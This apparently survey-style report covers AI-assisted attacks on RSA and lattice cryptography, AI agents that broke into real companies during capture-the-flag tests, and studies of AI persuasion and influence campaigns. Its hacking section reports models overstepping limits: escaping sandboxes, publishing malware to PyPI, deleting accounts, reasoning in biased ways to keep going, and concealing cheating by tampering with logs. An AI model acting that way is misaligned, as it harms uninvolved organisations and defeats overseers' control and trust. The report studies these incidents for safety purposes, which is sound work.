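AI agents helped set two records for factoring RSA numbers in September 2026. The start-up Cognition used its coding agent, Devin, to factor the 260-digit RSA-260 in about three weeks, using roughly $400,000 of computing. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored the somewhat larger RSA-896 with Claude and idle graphics processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In both cases, the AI wrote, tuned and ran software for an existing method, the number field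 sieve. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that this made the work four to eight times faster. It puts the price of breaking a 1024-bit key at about $30 million and judges 2048-bit keys, the usual minimum today, to be out of reach by a factor of about a hundred billion.

In November, Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers published two results on 1024-bit keys. One involved an attack that forges signatures without finding the private key, which another group had demonstrated in September. According to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), two AI agents repeated the attack in under four days, compared with five months for the earlier group. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and cut the computing from 1,380 core-years to 391, mainly by making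 the software more efficient. At two cents per core-hour, 391 core-years would cost about $70,000.

The attacker must also get the victim's signing device to answer about four billion requests, which would take 46 days at a thousand a second. DeepMind's agents ran the attack against a software imitation of such a device. The attack fails if the device computes each message's fingerprint itself, because the attacker then cannot control what the device signs.

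The other result is a way of factoring many 1024-bit keys at once. A preparation stage costs about as much as breaking one key, and each key after that costs about a thirtieth as much. At the price above, breaking a hundred keys would cost roughly $130 million instead of $3 billion. Nobody has implemented the method yet. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

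### Growth rates and actual costs

Some striking mathematical results of 2026 concern how fast the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, which is different from the time needed at any particular size. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. The hypothesis said that for *n* variables, the time any method needs in the worst case must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), where *c* is some fixed number above zero. The refutation proves that a method with slower growth exists.

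A method whose running time grows more slowly can still need more operations at every size people use. In an invented example, an old method takes 2ⁿ operations on a problem with *n* variables, and a new one takes 2^(100√*n*). The new method is vastly faster for a million variables, but at *n* = 256 it needs 2¹⁶⁰⁰ operations against the old method's 2²⁵⁶, and it does not catch up until *n* reaches 10,000. A deployed cipher has a fixed key size, so the refutation by itself does not break one. Researchers have since used the refutation to build attacks on certain lattice schemes, but the number of operations these attacks need grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially.

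A result that Anthropic published on 30 November shows the same gap for standards that people are adopting now. It describes a quantum computer attack on structured lattices, the basis of NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, and that older attacks need fewer. The new attack gains an advantage only as each component of the lattice grows, but the standards increase security by adding more components of the same size.

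CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. It advises organisations to use the highest security level they can and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not expose everything. Anthropic also looked for better attacks on unstructured lattices and found none, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence that schemes based on those lattices are sound.

### From a finding to harm

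A mathematical weakness causes harm only if people use the affected system, an attacker has the resources for the attack, the attacker has access to the data or the device, and someone wants to carry it out. Each published result fails or only partly meets at least one of the first three conditions.

| Result | Deployed target? | Affordable attack? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | no | yes | a public key |
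| HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 | no | no | a public key |
| Seven-round AES-128 | no, the real cipher has ten rounds | no | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs |
| Forged RSA-1024 signatures | only in outdated systems | yes, for a well-funded group | four billion signing requests |
| Structured-lattice standards | yes | no | recorded traffic or a public key |

If a model found an attack on 2048-bit RSA that ran in an hour on ordinary servers, attackers would have targets everywhere and need little computing power. They would also have a motive. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. The only remaining obstacle would be access to the data. An intelligence agency with years of stored traffic could start reading it at once, and replacing RSA would not protect the copies it already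 had. A criminal without such an archive would have to intercept new traffic. Forging signatures would require less access, because public keys are openly available and the attacker would only need a way to deliver the forged message or software.

The mathematics is the main obstacle to attacking a widely used cipher, so a purely intellectual skill can matter more here than in the design of chemical weapons. In every case so far, people chose the target and the companies reported what they found. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before it published. An attacker who found a flaw would keep it secret, and users would go on trusting the broken system.

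Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the present danger. In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency examined the claim. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence of such a break. But the day before, US agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Some deployed systems may therefore be weaker than the published results suggest.

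Replacing a weak cipher is slow. The HAWK attack took 60 hours to develop, while a US executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. Many attackers will not need a mathematical breakthrough in the meantime, because Mythos Preview has already found programming errors in major cryptographic libraries, the software that implements sound ciphers.

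## AI systems that break into computers

An AI agent that breaks into computers acts directly on the real world, because its commands immediately affect the network it attacks. It does not need a laboratory to carry out its ideas or a customer to accept its output.

### What current models can do

Breaking into a computer usually means finding a flaw in its software or settings and exploiting it. Developers test this skill with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges. By 2026 it was also testing whether its models could find flaws that nobody knew about.

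An incident in July 2026 showed that models could exploit such flaws outside a benchmark. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

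Independent testers have had trouble finding the limits of these models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tasks were too easy to set an upper bound on its abilities. The tasks covered general software work, which includes much of what a hacker does, but they did not test hacking directly.

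Unlike Stockfish or AlphaFold, Mythos 5 is a general model, though it has one very strong skill. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) noted that the earlier Mythos Preview was very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at working around restrictions. METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Such a model can be good at getting past obstacles without being good at judging whether it should.

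### Four exercises that reached real targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins it reported on 30 July. A fourth break-in, from January 2026, was in records that this search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, because one model attacked the same company in four separate runs. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

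All seven were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of the configuration error. It did not tell them which systems they could attack. The models had their normal safety training but, as is standard in such tests, ran without the filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's products.

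The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to end the exercise, but a second configuration error prevented the command from working. It tried to end the exercise seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information. The model raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated organisation in only 1 per cent of its written reasoning passages, and did not question whether it had permission in any of them.

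Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name nearly matched that of a real company. After failing to find the flag on the intended target, the model discovered the real company's web application and attacked that instead. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. It generally assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

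Mythos 5 tried to win by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

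The fourth model was an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The model ran many tests to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets, assumed the machines it found were other contestants' exercises, and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

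Three of the four models turned to outside systems only after they had lost or failed to break into their assigned target. The chess-playing models that edited the game's files were in a similar position.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models arguably had good reason to think everything they found was simulated, since Anthropic had told them so. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped by itself.

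A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves. The fuller assessment of 9 September examined both in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

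To test for biased reasoning, the researchers took the output that Mythos 5 had received from other systems during its run and showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and ignored the question in the rest. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies had to give a verdict each time and the original did not, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The gap was smaller for the research model, which labelled 31 per cent of the evidence as real while it was debating the question, compared with 66 per cent for fresh copies.

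The bias also grew during the run. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero.

### Reruns with altered evidence

Anthropic tested for recklessness by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, often after changing the evidence it sees. If a model attacks a system only because it thinks the system is simulated, strong signs that the system is real should make it stop.

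| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | none | acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns |
| | signs that the internet was real | still about 45% |
| | an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet | never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | none | acted against the company in 69% |
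| | a record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| | a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only reading data |
| | a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, after seeing the real company's name | none | stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | a fictitious company name | 0% |
| | a statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 100% |

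Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 noted that possibility from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the model was about as likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that the target was real clearly changed how likely it was to continue.

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof had no effect. Its behaviour depended on whether it judged that it had permission, but it almost never checked whether it did. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover this.

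The results also make the research model's decision to stop less reassuring. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 per cent chance within 500. But if the same bias affected every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Instructions became less effective within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its original run, so an instruction at the start may have had little effect by the end.

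Resampling restarts the model in the middle of a record already full of hacking. The model may persist partly because it is continuing that pattern, so it might behave better in the same situation without that history. The reruns are therefore better evidence of which changes affect a model's behaviour than of how often it would attack someone from a fresh start.

Other tests suggest that the models had no particular preference for attacking. When given a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, the research model always used it within four steps of discovering that its target was down. Opus 4.6 had tried to exit without being offered a working way to do so.

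It is unclear whether Mythos 5 really believed that it was in a simulation. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19 per cent of the actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the text suggested that the surroundings were real. But the tools can produce fabricated text, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

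### How other Claude models behave

Anthropic also built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if, for example, the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A second set of tests gave the model ordinary software and data tasks that it could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment.

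| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape during other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models tested, did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The exercise therefore shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad rather than that Claude models were steadily improving. Progress is clearer in the other column, where high rates for several older models also show that the tendency to overstep limits extends beyond hacking.

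These percentages come from exercises that were impossible to complete properly, in which an automated tester was trying to make the models misbehave, so they do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in normal use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly, that its surroundings were at least partly fake. But the July incidents showed that these models could not reliably recognise simulations, so they could cause real harm even if they misbehaved only when they believed they were in one.

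Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find a training decision that probably made the problem worse. The company had trained two versions of the model, only one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

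Another experiment supports a link with specification gaming. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus model on tasks it could cheat at. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight released models in the table did.

### An assigned goal and harmful means

There are substantial reasons to view the four incidents leniently. Anthropic had told the models to break into something, given them false information about their surroundings and set no limits on where they could look. The company found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Commenting on the July disclosure for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the OpenAI incident was more about containment than about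 a new kind of attacker, and that the same lessons applied to Claude.

But the false information does not excuse everything the models did. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real. Even in its first account, Anthropic acknowledged that a person in Mythos 5's position would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test. An accidental connection cannot explain that case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that these actions included social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information.

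Other companies' models have also broken into real systems. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed such a case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had done the same (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). There was no concealment in the four Claude incidents, but Painter told the Senate that the OpenAI agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to conceal it, including by interfering with logs.

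It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, but without a total number of runs, this count doesn't give a rate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Few of the 141,006 runs may have combined a failed target with an open connection, and the rate among those that did could be far higher. Even at one in 23,500, a company that runs more than a hundred thousand tests can expect several break-ins.

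METR agreed to investigate the Claude incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have also analysed the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes their analyses and reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

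In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment. The reviewers relied only on that report, not the incident records, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the process changed none of the conclusions. It expects different terms for future reviews.

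The incidents create a legal problem similar to the one created by pricing software. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an autonomous system does the damage. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which does not depend on intent, for AI agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

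### People who attack with AI

Someone who wants to break into computers can supply the harmful goal themselves and use any capable model that follows their instructions, even if the model isn't reckless. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes a December 2025 congressional hearing about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets.

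Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing in September 2026, said the number of cyber incidents involving AI was accelerating. Liu reports that Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, was concerned that policymakers do not know the full scale of incidents involving agents because many may never become public.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the same hearing that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial equipment, though not necessarily inventing new ones. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

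Software that makes existing attacks faster and cheaper can do a great deal of harm, because criminals can often choose among many victims. Suppose an attack works against one organisation in 200. A criminal who can try 20 organisations a month will succeed about once every ten months. With software that can try 2,000 a month, the same criminal will succeed about ten times a month, even though no organisation has become easier to break into. The advantage is smaller for someone who wants to attack one particular, well-defended target.

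The evidence so far mostly supports McKerchar's view that basic security still determines whether an attack succeeds. Claude got in through weak passwords, and the Monterrey attacker could not get in because passwords had been changed. The OpenAI agents' escape is an important exception, because nobody can fix a flaw before knowing it exists. If criminals gain the same ability to exploit unknown flaws, good security practice will protect organisations less than it does now. Many organisations do not have even that protection, and Gaudette told the senators that a large number of small and midsize US utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively.

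## AI systems that persuade people

An AI system that can persuade people doesn't need its own laboratory or network connection, because the people it persuades can act for it. If it were persuasive enough, a system that only writes text could in principle accomplish anything that people can do.

### Persuasion as a source of power

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that software skilled only at persuasion could change who holds power, even without general intelligence or goals of its own. He describes tools that analyse which messages work on which people, choose what people see in their news feeds, talk to people directly as chatbots, or coach users on how to win someone over. Most of these already existed in weak form. Kokotajlo expected them to improve before generally capable AI arrives, because they benefit from progress in language models and can learn from millions of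 conversations, which provide much faster and more reliable feedback than earlier propagandists had.

In Kokotajlo's account, political and religious movements turn persuasion into power. A movement can use AI persuasion tools to win converts and keep its members loyal. Larger movements have more money and data, so they can build better tools and grow further. People would still do all the planning, and many would willingly use the tools on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already held. Kokotajlo thought the likely result was fewer, more powerful movements that are harder to leave. Since every movement is wrong about something, this would also entrench mistakes and make it harder for a society to notice and solve its problems.

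Kokotajlo's forecast was more modest than this scenario. He expected slow progress and improving defences, with a harmful effect on public reasoning but "not a massive one". He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment. He later called the post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", a mistake.

One objection is that the ideas that spread best with new tools will probably resemble those that already spread well, since movements have always tried to appeal to people. A movement whose goals almost nobody likes would still be at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo answers that technology may change faster than ideas can adapt to it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* discusses another objection, that power is mostly an efficient market, so easy ways of gaining it are rare, and that people adapt to new tricks. The strength of these objections depends partly on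 how persuasive AI is, which researchers can measure.

### How far one conversation moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A ten-point effect therefore means that the average rating moved by ten points, not that ten per cent of people changed sides.

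A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would make it 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

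The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But it made some models less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62 per cent of claims by the March version of GPT-4o as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

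The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Small models can also become persuasive. In one experiment, a small open model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could use this method to avoid the safeguards on the largest models. However, the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, to pick its replies.

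### Better than which people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Results varied widely between studies, depending mostly on the model, the subject and whether there was a real conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models were more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade.

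*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. In three of its experiments, AI models and people tried to change strangers' views on ten UK policy questions in live text chats with a median length of 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
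|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | four days' notice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | chose the issues, about eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

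Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards, their persuasive effect was 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

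The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

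AI can fairly be called superhuman at this task, since it beat average writers, paid persuaders and some of the world's best debaters. But the task suited AI, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text and a typed chat with a stranger may not draw on the skills that made them experts. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, did no better than the tournament's top performers. The experiments also left out successful politicians, negotiators and salespeople, and anyone the listener already knew and trusted. They provide no evidence that AI is better than the best humans at persuading people in person.

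### From opinions to actions

An AI system that relies on people to act may need to do more than change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to talk with an AI model, then invited them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

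Different instructions worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The researchers found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but a model's effect on opinions is still a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

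The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* tested whether persuasion affects payments. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The bonus was also a small windfall, which is much easier to give away than savings.

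Evidence about votes is less direct. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss research in which conversations with AI changed which candidate voters preferred. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive chat moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points in a hypothetical ballot. Neither result measures actual votes. An election may also come long after the conversation, when the effect may have weakened. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

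None of these experiments tested obedience, in which someone carries out an instruction they would otherwise have ignored. The nearest evidence comes from real deceptions. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes Russian operatives who posed as government officials and tricked schools in Latin America into holding events useful for anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The operatives used ChatGPT for tasks such as translation, editing and internal reports. The schools complied because they thought the request came from an authority, so the trick did not require superhuman skill at argument. On a smaller scale, GPT-4 also relied on a false identity when it asked for help with a CAPTCHA.

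### When nobody has to listen

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss the topic with the AI. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose what to talk about. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other users had an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

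The open chat moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. In a hypothetical ballot, the hidden persuasion changed support by one percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that fits easily into talk about work and money and had added features that encouraged such talk. But even among users who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect of a passing remark was only about a fifth of that of the sustained argument in the open chat.

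Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people per conversation but would also be easier to catch, since outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers over time.

These results count against the fear that a company could easily change its users' politics by altering a chatbot's hidden instructions. They are less informative about a company that trained its model specifically to persuade, or that did so for years. Velez and colleagues also note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

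### Influence campaigns in 2026

Covert political campaigns also struggle to get people to pay attention. Michigan Public (2024) quoted OpenAI's Ben Nimmo as saying that AI helped such campaigns produce and translate more material but did not help with their main challenge, distribution. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) likewise found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production.

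On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian campaign ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The campaign used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting falsehoods reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials.

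The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. It also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles were more likely to be read because the outlets already had readers who trusted them, while the accounts posting the comments had no such audience and did not gain one by generating more comments.

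Much of the work done with ChatGPT was clerical. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that the Russian operatives used it to update their bosses. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says this was their main use, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

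Other campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 fit this pattern. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel, another attempt to borrow credibility. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a Chinese campaign against American data centres and reports no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

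It is hard to tell from these cases whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. An official denial is evidence that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, so the most successful ones may be missing. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

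### Competing voices and powerful listeners

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people a campaign reaches. If one voter in 20 has a conversation that moves their opinion by 12.9 points, the average across all voters moves by about 0.6 points. If the effect fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 0.1 points would remain some months later.

Opponents can reduce the effect further. In the experiments, no opponent answered the AI's arguments, whereas a real campaign faces journalists, rivals and officials who issue denials. If both sides use equally persuasive AI, their efforts will partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that build the best models, because they decide which positions those models will argue for. Kokotajlo raises a similar concern about unequal access to persuasion tools.

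Competing voices help only if people hear them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI system could also influence a person's allies, their constituents and nearly all the information they see. People often keep a false belief when those they trust share it, so they might not come to believe the truth. Such a system would need far more access to people's lives than the chatbot Velez and colleagues tested.

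An AI system might need to persuade only a few people. A comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be obvious first targets. A leader who controls money, staff and computers can do far more for the system than thousands of ordinary voters can, and one who consults it every day gives it many chances to persuade them. The experiments measured average effects on paid volunteers, mostly on questions where they lost nothing by changing their minds, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could talk a powerful person into a decision with serious downsides, especially one with advisers who disagree.

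## AI research skill and teams of specialised systems

The skills a narrow AI system lacks limit the harm it can do only while those skills remain unavailable to it. If it is good at AI research, it could help build a successor that has them. It may also not need to acquire them if it can work with other systems that already have them.

### Bostrom's superpowers

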